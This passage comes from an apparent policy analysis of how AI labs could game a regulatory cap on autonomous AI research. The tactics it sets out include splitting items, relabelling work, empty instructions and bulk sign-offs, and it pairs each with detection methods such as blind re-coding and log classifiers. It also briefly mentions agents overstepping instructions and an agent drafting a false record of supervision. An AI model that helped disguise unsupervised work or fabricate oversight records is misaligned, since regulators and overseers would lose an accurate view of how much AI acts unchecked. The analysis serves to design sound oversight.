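A regulator could respond to splitting as bank regulators do, by treating related items as one. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* explains that a bank must combine cash transactions across all its branches if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. In an example from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of these transactions, someone deposits $5,000 in a personal account and later that day $6,000 in an employer's account. If the bank knows the same person made both deposits, it must count them as $11,000.

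In 87 of the 235 investigations for which TIGTA had usable seizure documents, banks had added up same-day transactions and filed reports, generally without the customers realising. But a customer can avoid the same-day rule by coming back the next day, which is why the law also needs an offence based on purpose. A lab could similarly spread its changes over several weeks if the regulator combined only those made in the same week. Linking items by subject would be harder to avoid. A separate US rule for businesses that receive cash, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), covers several payments for the same transaction or for "related transactions".

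In the fictional lab, a rule that combined all changes for the same experiment would turn the 900 reviewed pieces back into 400 items and return the counted share to 60%. However, the lab could use the same rule to merge its autonomous work. The banking rule can err towards combining too much because customers gain nothing when a bank adds their deposits together, but the lab would gain whenever the regulator accepted that two autonomous experiments were related. It could present 600 autonomous experiments as 266 research projects and say that it was only following the rule.

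Some groups would also contain both reviewed and autonomous work. If one reviewed part made a whole group count as assisted, the lab could attach one autonomous item to each of 334 reviewed ones and report 266/666 again. If one autonomous part made a whole group count as autonomous, a single unchecked script could change the label of a project that people had supervised closely for a month. An honest lab would then have reason to split its projects, and the regulator would again have to judge which splits were legitimate.

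### Defining an item by what it is for

*Comprehension Audits* defines a contribution without reference to size, as a meaningful unit of work that a person or team is accountable for and that changes the organisation's products or beliefs. Examples include a completed experiment with its conclusions and a change to a training recipe. Correcting the spelling in a comment would probably not qualify, so most padding would not count. A lab also could not turn one experiment into ten contributions just by submitting its code in ten parts or restarting its agent nine times.

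But purposes can also be broad or narrow. The geometry test is meant to show whether a filter works, the filter is meant to improve the training data, and better data is meant to produce a better model. A lab could lower the counted share by describing its reviewed work at the level of the filter and its autonomous work at the level of the training data, and both descriptions would be accurate.

The paper proposes the definition for choosing work to audit, where the boundaries between contributions matter less. Auditors choose contributions and question the people responsible, so they don't need a total. A cap would need one, so someone would have to draw the boundary around every contribution. If the lab drew the boundaries, it could divide some work more finely than other work. If auditors drew them, they would need time and technical knowledge, and they might disagree. Larger units would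 mean fewer contributions, so each disagreement would affect the share more. With only 40 contributions in a quarter, moving one from autonomous to assisted changes the counted share by 2.5 percentage points.

### Weighting items by size

Another option is to give every item a weight and cap the autonomous share of the total weight. If the weights of the parts always add up to the weight of the whole, splitting and merging don't change the share. Cutting the 400 reviewed items into 900 would leave their combined weight the same, as would merging the 600 autonomous items into 266 groups, so the autonomous share would stay at 60%. Trivial tasks would add very little to the total. This is the most complete fix for splitting and merging, but it gives the lab a reason to manipulate the weights instead.

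If the lab estimated the weights itself, it would be in the same position as the Czech officials. They had to value each project as a whole, which should have made splitting contracts pointless, but values still bunched below the limit. A lab could estimate two days for an autonomous experiment and four days for a reviewed one of the same size, and it would be hard to show that either estimate was dishonest.

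Measured quantities leave less room for this, but each has a weakness. If work were weighted by lines of code, a lab could lengthen its reviewed changes, perhaps by including program-generated files. If it were weighted by the hours an agent worked, a faster agent would reduce the weight of the autonomous work while doing the same amount.

Computing power is probably the hardest of these to fake. *Comprehension Audits* argues that labs already track what their large computing jobs are for, and Choussat and Khoja would have inspectors start with the jobs that use the most. But computing power is spread unevenly across research. If a single training run used 60% of a lab's total, people could review that run, leave everything else to agents and report an autonomous share of 40%. The unreviewed work could include all the small experiments used to decide what went into the run.

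## How could autonomous work be relabelled as assisted?

If the fictional lab records 200 of its 600 autonomous items as assisted, its counted autonomous share falls from 60% to 40% of its 1,000 items. Splitting items may leave a trace, such as many tiny items, but a lab that relabels still reports 1,000 items of the usual sizes.

To meet a cap of c, a lab with A autonomous items and H other items has to relabel A − c(A + H) items as assisted. For example, a lab whose agents did 900 of 1,000 items alone would have to relabel 500 to meet a 40% cap. How hard that is depends on where the rule draws the line between autonomous and assisted work. No regulator has drawn that line. In September and October 2026, three leading developers published measures of how much of their research AI does, but each measured something different.

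### What the companies measure now

Google's measure looks most like a counted share. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report for the model of that name, finds that some parts of AI research are "getting automated, but humans remain involved". Google reportedly classes a pull request as fully autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. The share classed this way reportedly rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. The September figure is consistent with Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), which reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of Google's production code.

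Suppose a researcher asks an agent for a data filter and then asks it to fix a bug. The pull request counts as fully autonomous because she has given only two rounds of instruction. If she asks for one more change, the pull request no longer counts as fully autonomous.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by their tasks. Epoch AI found those tasks too broad for tracking AI research, so it listed more than sixty of its own and rated how far current AI automates each one.

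| Rating | Name | What people and AI do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient but doesn't change how people work |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up parts of the task; the human "mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks "under close human direction" |
| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; the human "supervises, course-corrects, and approves outputs" |
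| 5 | Autonomous | AI works "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute. It reports that the company's model Claude led 26% of the research work as of August 2026, a figure repeated in the headline of Campbell's (2026) Engadget article, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Over 90% of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher.

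The 26% is not the same as an autonomous share, because at level 4 a person still supervises the work and approves the result. If that person does so properly, an autonomy cap would treat the work as assisted. Only level 5 is clearly autonomous, so Anthropic's share under a cap could be well below 26%. It could also be higher, if much of the human involvement at levels 3 and 4 is less substantial than the definitions suggest.

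OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a day. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories of work, such as designing, building and analysing, but it did not rate the work from 0 to 5 or give a single figure for the autonomous share.

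### Why the figures cannot be compared

OpenAI's agents work 3.1 days for every human day, which is 3.1/4.1, or 76%, of the total working time. This doesn't show that OpenAI is far ahead of Anthropic's 26% and Google's 11.9%, because an agent's time counts whether a researcher is reading every line it writes or has gone home. Ten agents working side by side for an hour also add ten agent-hours, even if nine of them are repeating failed attempts at the same bug.

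Google's figure covers pull requests, which leave out much of the work of choosing experiments and interpreting results. Anthropic's covers research more broadly, but someone has to judge what "leads" means. The three labs could be working in much the same way and still report these numbers.

Anthropic's figures for AI's share of its work vary widely. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026. In August, AI did over 90% of the company's research work at "collaborates" or higher but led only 26%. These figures are compatible because a model can write nearly all of the code while a person decides what it should write and reads it afterwards.

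The fictional lab shows how far apart the definitions can be. Suppose agents write the code for all 1,000 items, and people take part as follows:

| Human involvement | Items |
|---|---|
| One brief instruction, no check | 300 |
| Two brief instructions, no check | 100 |
| Three or more empty instructions, such as "carry on", and no check | 200 |
| One broad instruction, then a careful check that finds nothing to fix | 150 |
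| Detailed direction throughout, then a careful check | 250 |

Assume that the brief instructions are too slight to direct the work materially. The 600 unchecked items are then autonomous, as before. Depending on the definition, though, the lab could report any of these shares:

| What the lab counts | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent wrote the code | 1,000 | 100% |
| AI led the work or did it alone (levels 4 and 5) | 750 | 75% |
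| Nobody materially directed or checked the work | 600 | 60% |
| The work took fewer than three rounds of instruction | 550 | 55% |
| Nobody intervened after the initial instruction | 450 | 45% |

A lab that could choose its own definition could lower its reported share from 60% to 45% without relabelling anything. Counting rounds gives 55%, which is close to the true 60% but covers a different set of items. It includes 150 items that people checked with care and omits 200 that nobody checked.

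### The cheapest move across each line

There is no public evidence that any company makes the moves described here. Without a cap, the companies have no limit to evade, and they designed their measures to describe their progress. OpenAI calls its own efforts preliminary. A regulator that used one of these definitions to enforce a cap would need to know how easily a lab could get round it.

Under a three-round rule, a researcher could send an empty third instruction, such as "looks good, continue". She could also split a single instruction, such as "write the filter, test it and submit it", into three messages, which would count as three rounds with no more thought behind them. The fictional lab has 550 autonomous items by this definition, so it has to relabel 150 of them as assisted to reach 40%. It could do this by sending one extra message on each of the 100 items with two instructions,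 and two extra on each of 50 of the items with one. At ten seconds each, those 200 messages would take 33 minutes.

On Epoch AI's scale, the easiest way for a lab to move a project from level 5 to level 4 is to appoint a researcher as its nominal lead, with the authority to correct and approve the work. Her name alone may be enough for the lab to record the project as supervised, even if she approves the work without examining it.

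If the cap also covered level 4, the lab would have to make its work look like level 3, where a human directs the work closely, to evade it. An agent could turn a researcher's broad request into twelve detailed steps, and the researcher could paste them back one at a time. In the transcript, the researcher would appear to direct every stage of the experiment, although the agent had planned all of it.

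A lab might be able to relabel autonomous work without changing its records item by item, because Epoch AI rates types of task, and one type can cover a mixture of work. One of its categories is monitoring runs, which means watching models as they train and catching and fixing problems. Suppose people supervise the agents that do this during office hours, but not at night or at weekends. If the lab gave all monitoring a rating of 4 based on the daytime work, the unsupervised hours would not count towards the autonomous share.

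A rule that counted work as autonomous only if no human intervened would be even weaker, because one trivial correction, such as renaming a variable, would make the work count as assisted. Gaps in the data could also help a lab. OpenAI left sessions out of its success rates if the classifier was uncertain of the outcome, and its figures on coding agents cover most but not all of their use. Both choices are reasonable in a first attempt at measurement, but under a cap, a lab could benefit from making its autonomous sessions hard to classify or running them in tools it didn't track.

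A lab could also count review by another AI as human assistance. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change to its code, and estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. These reviews are a useful safeguard, but they involve no human checking. If a lab's database recorded only that work had been reviewed, and not by whom, an agent's work could be labelled assisted because another agent had read it, without anyone entering false information.

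Several of these moves would avoid the cap legally. If the rule only counted messages, a report based on empty third instructions would be accurate. A record naming someone as the supervisor of a project she had never opened would probably be false, although a lab could argue that "supervisor" meant only that she was responsible for it.

### When the label is honestly unclear

Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective", and people rating in good faith could disagree about many items. One example is the AI safety project on which Anthropic's agents outperformed two human researchers. According to Anthropic, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents then designed every experiment over 800 cumulative hours. A rater could call the project assisted, because choosing the problem and defining success are a large part of directing research, or autonomous, because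 nobody directed the experiments.

The same difficulty comes up in everyday work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Such a session is assisted if "materially directing" means deciding what to do, but looks much closer to autonomous if it means deciding how.

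That study also found that Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows the field well. This is a problem for any rule that counts instructions. An expert might describe an experiment so precisely that the agent gets it right the first time, while a novice sends five vague messages and accepts the result without understanding it. The expert had more influence on the work, but a three-round rule would class only her item as autonomous.

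Counts of instructions also change as models improve. Anthropic says the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude mid-task fell steadily for a year. A researcher who checks results as carefully as ever will send fewer corrections if the model makes fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes, rather than less supervision, could explain part of Google's reported rise from 7.5% to 11.9%.

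Honest mistakes should go in both directions, however. Suppose the fictional lab wrongly records a fraction e of its autonomous items as assisted, and a fraction f of its assisted items as autonomous. Its counted share becomes

(A(1 − e) + Hf) / (A + H)

If the lab mislabels 10% of each kind, it reports (540 + 40)/1,000, or 58%, two points below the true share. To report 40%, it would have to mislabel a third of its autonomous items and none of its assisted ones. Ordinary confusion is unlikely to produce that pattern. Pressure could, without anyone deciding to cheat, if hundreds of researchers each settled their doubtful cases in the company's favour.

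### When Chinese firms relabelled expenses as research

Tax authorities face a similar problem when they reward research, because companies can relabel other spending as research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, studied a programme that lowered the profit tax rate for firms whose research spending passed a set percentage of sales. After a 2008 reform, the threshold was 3%, 4% or 6%, depending on the firm's size, and qualifying firms paid 15% instead of 25%.

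Reported research spending clustered at the thresholds. To find out whether the research was real, the researchers looked at the firms' other administrative expenses, which were the easiest to relabel as research. These expenses dropped abruptly, relative to sales, among firms that had just reached the threshold, as one would expect if some of them had reported ordinary office costs as research. A real increase in research spending would not obviously explain why their other expenses fell at exactly that point.

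Using a model, the researchers estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled and that the other three-quarters or so was real. They estimate that doubling a firm's real research would raise its productivity by 9%. The programme therefore seems to have led to a good deal of real research as well as false reporting, much as the English waiting-time targets led to both faster treatment and some gaming.

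If the same proportion of the fictional lab's 600 recorded assisted items had been relabelled, about 145 of them would really be autonomous. The lab would report an autonomous share of 40%, but the true share would be about 54.5%. The proportion might not be the same under an autonomy cap, because the Chinese estimate depends on an economic model and the incentives differ. The Chinese firms stood to gain a large tax cut for reaching a threshold, whereas a lab would be trying to avoid a penalty or the cost of human review.

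Labs might also find relabelling easier because they have no established record of how much humans direct the work. Research spending, including salaries, is recorded in accounts, and an auditor can ask what an employee did. The closest equivalent to the administrative expenses is probably researchers' time. If a lab recorded 50% more assisted work but its staff spent no more hours directing or checking agents, the regulator would have a reason to ask for an explanation.

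### Employers who decide whether the law covers them

New York City's Local Law 144 is closer in subject to an autonomy cap because its coverage depends on how much a human contributes to a decision. Since July 2023, the city has enforced its requirement that employers using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply.

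For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the tools from 13. This doesn't establish that the other employers broke the law, because some may have used no automated tools and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that theirs fell outside the definition. An outsider can't tell these cases apart from the missing documents alone, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

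Nearly all of the published audits also reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as a sign of possible discrimination. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have decided that the law did not cover its tool and published nothing. Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

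This shows how hard a rule is to enforce when the regulated company makes the classification and does not have to explain it. It does not measure relabelling, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. A regulator enforcing an autonomy cap would start with some advantages, since it would know which developers the rule covered and would receive a total number of items. But a lab that quietly classed the doubtful work within that total as assisted would be as hard to fault as an employer that had published no audit.

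### Classifying work from full logs

A regulator could respond by requiring labs to classify each piece of work as autonomous or assisted from the agent's records, instead of asking the researcher who did the work to label it. Agents leave detailed records of the instructions they receive, the commands they run and the files they change, and the lab would have to keep all of these.

Using a model to classify sessions already works on a large scale. For its study of coding sessions, Anthropic had a model label the transcripts and checked the labels against data that the software recorded automatically. OpenAI used a classifier on its own researchers' sessions. A classifier that reads content would not count "looks good, continue" as human assistance, because it could detect that the message had no effect on the work. It could also distinguish an expert who gave one precise instruction from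 someone who typed a single vague line.

Logs are much less informative about what happens away from the keyboard. If two researchers worked out every detail of an experiment at a whiteboard and then gave an agent a two-line summary, the logs would make their work look almost autonomous. Another researcher might paste in a page of expert instructions written by a different agent, which would make his work look closely directed. A regulator that also had the second agent's logs could match the two texts, which is one reason to require every log, including those from tools that a lab regards as minor.

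The lab would probably also run the classifier, so it could try ten versions of the instructions that define "material" direction and keep the one that gave the lowest share of autonomous work. A regulator could prevent this by writing the instructions itself and testing them on examples whose correct labels it had already settled. The regulator would still have to make sure that the lab handed over complete logs.

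### Blind re-coding by outsiders

Outsiders could also reclassify a random sample of items from the lab's complete list. Two people would separately classify each item from the evidence, using the definition in the rule and without seeing the lab's label. The regulator would then compare their answers with the lab's.

Large schemes would be easy to find this way. After the fictional lab relabels 200 items, a third of its 600 recorded assisted items are really autonomous. If the coders looked at just ten of the 600, the chance that they would pick no relabelled item is less than 2%. If they looked at 60, they would expect to find about 20, and could estimate the true share:

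0.40 + 0.60 × (20/60) = 60%

The margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so the regulator could be confident that the lab was well over its 40% cap. If two coders each spent half an hour per item, the exercise would take 60 hours a quarter.

Small schemes are harder to detect. Suppose the lab's true share is 43% and it relabels 30 items to get to 40%. A sample of 60 items recorded as assisted would contain about three of them. If the coders honestly disagreed with the lab on 10% of the items, they would flag around six anyway, and three more would hardly stand out. Sampling the items recorded as autonomous would help, since an honest lab should also have mislabelled some assisted work as autonomous. If nearly all the errors favoured the lab, the regulator would have better grounds for suspicion, though it would need a larger sample to be sure.

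The regulator would also have to know how often the coders agreed with each other. Agreement on 80% of items sounds high, but two people who each called 40% of items autonomous at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). A standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, is

(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If independent coders couldn't do better than that, a regulator would struggle to justify fining a lab for reaching a different answer. It would do better to fix the definition first.

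Access is the main practical obstacle, but a recent case is somewhat encouraging. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to assess how far AI was speeding up its research. METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data it received over about 11 weeks (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic has also said that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor measures such as the share of its research led by AI.

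But Anthropic supplied the data that METR analysed. For blind re-coding, outsiders would need to choose the sample from a list that the lab could not edit, because a lab that selected the items could leave out the embarrassing ones. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

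Redactions of that kind would interfere less with re-coding. The coders would need to read confidential experiments, but they could publish the number and direction of disagreements without describing any experiment. The public would have to trust the coders, as it has to trust METR. Even with full access, careful people will sometimes be unsure what happened. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained uncertain about it.

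### Counting doubtful items as autonomous

A regulator could instead treat every item as autonomous unless the lab can show that a human materially directed or checked it. New York's law in effect does the opposite, since an employer that considers its tool exempt does not have to publish anything.

Suppose 450 of the fictional lab's items are clearly autonomous, 250 are clearly assisted and 300 are doubtful. Half of the doubtful items are actually autonomous, so the true share is still 60%. If the lab may count all 300 as assisted, it reports 45% and needs to review only 50 more items to meet the 40% cap. If it must count them all as autonomous, it starts at 75%. It can lower that to 60% by producing evidence that people directed or checked the other 150 doubtful items, but it must then review another 200 items to meet the cap.

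With this default, the cap therefore requires as much extra review as it would if every label were correct. The paperwork for the 150 items would take 25 hours at ten minutes each. Publishing both extremes would also be useful. A lab that reported "between 45% and 75%" would show the regulator how much of its figure depended on judgement, which a report of "40%" hides.

The rule would be harsh on labs whose researchers direct agents well but write little down. It would encourage them to keep better records, which would help anyone investigating an accident later, but also to produce records just to satisfy the rule. A researcher who talked through an experiment with a colleague would have to reconstruct the conversation afterwards. Another who had ignored his agents all week could ask one of them to draft a convincing account of his supervision, and his records might look better than the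 first researcher's.

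## How could bulk approvals make autonomous work count as reviewed?

If a rule asks for proof of human review, a lab can meet it with almost no review. Someone opens a list of finished agent work, glances at it and approves everything. Each approved item then counts as assisted, with a person's name and a date beside it.

The fictional lab has to turn 200 of its 600 autonomous items into assisted ones to reach the 40% cap. If a proper review takes an hour, doing this honestly takes 200 hours. A researcher who spends 30 seconds on each item can approve all 200 in 100 minutes. The lab reports 40% either way, but after the bulk approval its true autonomous share is still 60%.

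The temptation to approve work in bulk grows as agents produce more. Suppose the agents' output rises to 6,000 autonomous items a quarter while people still review 400. To bring the autonomous share down to 40%, the lab needs another 3,440 reviews. That is full-time work for about seven people if each review takes an hour, but one person could do it in under 29 hours at 30 seconds per review.

### Why people approve work they haven't read

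Sometimes a manager orders bulk approvals, for example by telling one researcher to clear the approval queue every Friday afternoon. But a conscientious reviewer may also approve changes in bulk because 60 arrived today and she has time to read eight. Even a reviewer with plenty of time may barely look, because the last 200 changes were fine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output without checking it enough. If one change in 200 has a serious fault and each review takes an hour, a full-time reviewer will go about five weeks between finding one fault and the next.

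There are signs of both overload and trust inside the labs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago but now have to ask a second model to read the first one's output. Two people's remarks don't establish what a whole company does, but neither researcher describes an attempt to deceive anyone.

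Bulk approvals may leave similar records whatever the reason for them, but their timing could differ. An overloaded reviewer works faster when the queue is long. A reviewer who has come to trust the agents gets faster month after month, regardless of queue length. A reviewer acting on orders might approve hundreds of items in one sitting just before the quarterly report.

Fines are less effective against reviewers' misplaced trust in AI than against managers' orders to approve its work, but holding reviewers personally accountable may help with misplaced trust. *Comprehension Audits* cites a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

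### How often users approve what an agent proposes

The best data on inattentive approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in 2026, reported that users accept 93% of these requests and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. By August the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

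Many users also let the agent skip some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful user would have approved them too. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

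The testers may have been less careful in a test environment than they would be with their own code. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since the same article announced auto mode, an automated check that would replace most of these requests. Approving a single command is also a much smaller decision than approving an experiment. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people engage more when the decision is large and easy to understand.

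Under an autonomy cap, a click on a permission request should not count as a review. One session can produce dozens of clicks, and a lab could present each as evidence of human direction. A record that someone read and changed the agent's plan would be much better evidence.

In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, far more than the testers did. But work that only auto mode has checked still counts as autonomous, so a lab that went back to manual clicking could report a lower autonomous share while stopping fewer dangerous commands. This doesn't mean that automated checks can replace real review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, auto mode missed 17%, and Anthropic said that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

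### What happened to code review in open-source AI projects

Frontier labs don't publish their review records, but open-source projects do. For *Comprehension Audits*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield collected pull requests from 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. The sample contained between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The researchers compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common.

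They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. They also separated out 42 high-volume accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter.

| Pull requests | Reviewed, March 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Reviewed, June 2026, weighted by contributor | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
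| No AI use detected | 78.0% | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| AI use detected | none detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| High-volume accounts | 48.2% | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Before any weighting, people reviewed pull requests with detected AI use less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points over the study period. The gap disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of core contributors. This suggests that much of the gap comes from projects where few people merge a lot of AI-written code, and that reviewers in well-staffed projects are about as likely to review an AI-written change as any other. A cap that counted pull requests would still include the unweighted gap, because it would count each one equally regardless of the project's staffing.

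The share of pull requests that were reviewed fell furthest for the high-volume accounts, from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026. Part of this drop reflects a changing mix of projects. Among projects active throughout the study, the quarterly median was about 40%. The researchers defined these accounts by volume alone, so they can't say how much of the work AI wrote.

The comment rate changed more than the review rate. In early 2024, reviewers left 3.96 comments per thousand lines in the pull requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level in pull requests with no detected AI use and to 36% in those with it. The review rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed close to 80%, so a regulator that counted only reviews would have seen almost no change.

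Fewer comments per line suggest that reviewers pay less attention but don't prove it, and the researchers themselves call the decline "suggestive". The paper's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments on it fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so most of the fall in comments per line comes from the extra lines. Some of those lines may be in program-generated files that nobody needs to read. Automated reviewers may also catch simple mistakes before a person looks, and a person who finds a problem may tell the agent to fix it without leaving a comment.

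A missing review record doesn't prove inattention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but notes that maintainers may have inspected some without leaving a trace. Human comments also varied by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found an average of 1.31 on pull requests from Copilot and 0.05 on those from Codex. None of these projects faced a cap, so the studies show how review changes as the volume of code grows, not how people behave when they need approvals to satisfy a regulator.

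### Doctors who approved denials in batches

Health insurance is a closer parallel, because many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used a computer system called PxDx to compare each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which it would pay. When they didn't match, a company doctor signed the refusal, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file, according to former employees. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

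Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if each claim had taken five minutes. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

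The motive seems to have been to avoid the cost of review. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. The doctor who developed the system said that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. An AI lab with thousands of small code changes would have the same reason to approve them in bulk.

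Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. Patients sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). California law allows only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions. The judge answered that, if the allegations are true, the algorithm makes the decisions, and a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

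That ruling decided only whether the complaint was legally adequate. The judge also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the claims about PxDx, because Cigna provided unrebutted evidence that the system had not processed their cases. In its formal reply, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), so no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

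A former Cigna official told ProPublica that the system's planners thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. A lab's lawyers might likewise approve 30-second reviews if the rule required only a sign-off. The judge's reasoning suggests that they would have less room to do so if the rule specified who must make the decision rather than who must sign.

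### When a human review is only symbolic

European courts and regulators have already had to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. So a company can try to avoid the article by adding a human at the end of the process.

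Uber tried this argument before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which issued three linked judgments on Uber and its rival Ola in April 2023. One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software flagged the drivers, and then two members of Uber's risk team took the final step. Uber's internal rules required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output.

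The court decided this was not enough for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers. The court treated the fourth driver differently because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, reports that the court overturned a lower court's finding on this point and considered the reviews "not… much more than a purely symbolic act".

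According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the Ola case was mainly about access to information, including how Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver and allocated journeys. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists both among the processes on the two platforms that the court regarded as automated decisions.

EU guidelines on Article 22 similarly treat a decision as not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account when making the final decision, according to a passage quoted by Zwenneblog (2022). The Dutch data protection authority went further in a consultation draft in March 2025. As PPC Land describes it, the draft requires human assessors to have genuine authority to overrule the algorithm and to use that authority when warranted, so a rubber stamp does not qualify.

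A regulator could adapt these tests to research. Suppose an agent reports that a new data filter improves a model's geometry. A reviewer would fail the tests of both information and authority if she saw only the agent's summary and her manager would add the filter whatever she decided. She would pass if she opened the results, asked for another run and had the power to reject the filter. Uber's experience also suggests that a written procedure won't be enough without evidence that reviewers followed it.

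The penalties can be large. In 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber nearly €825 million for suspending or removing drivers automatically. According to *Automated decisions*, a notice from the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in those decisions, so the case was not about symbolic review. Euronext reports that Uber denies ever automating permanent removals and considers the fine disproportionate.

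Enforcement in both industries had help from people with a reason to complain, such as a driver who loses an account or a patient who receives a $350 bill. No one has a similar reason to complain when a researcher approves an experiment without reading it, so a regulator enforcing a cap would have to find the symbolic reviews itself.

### Minimum times, quotas and planted errors

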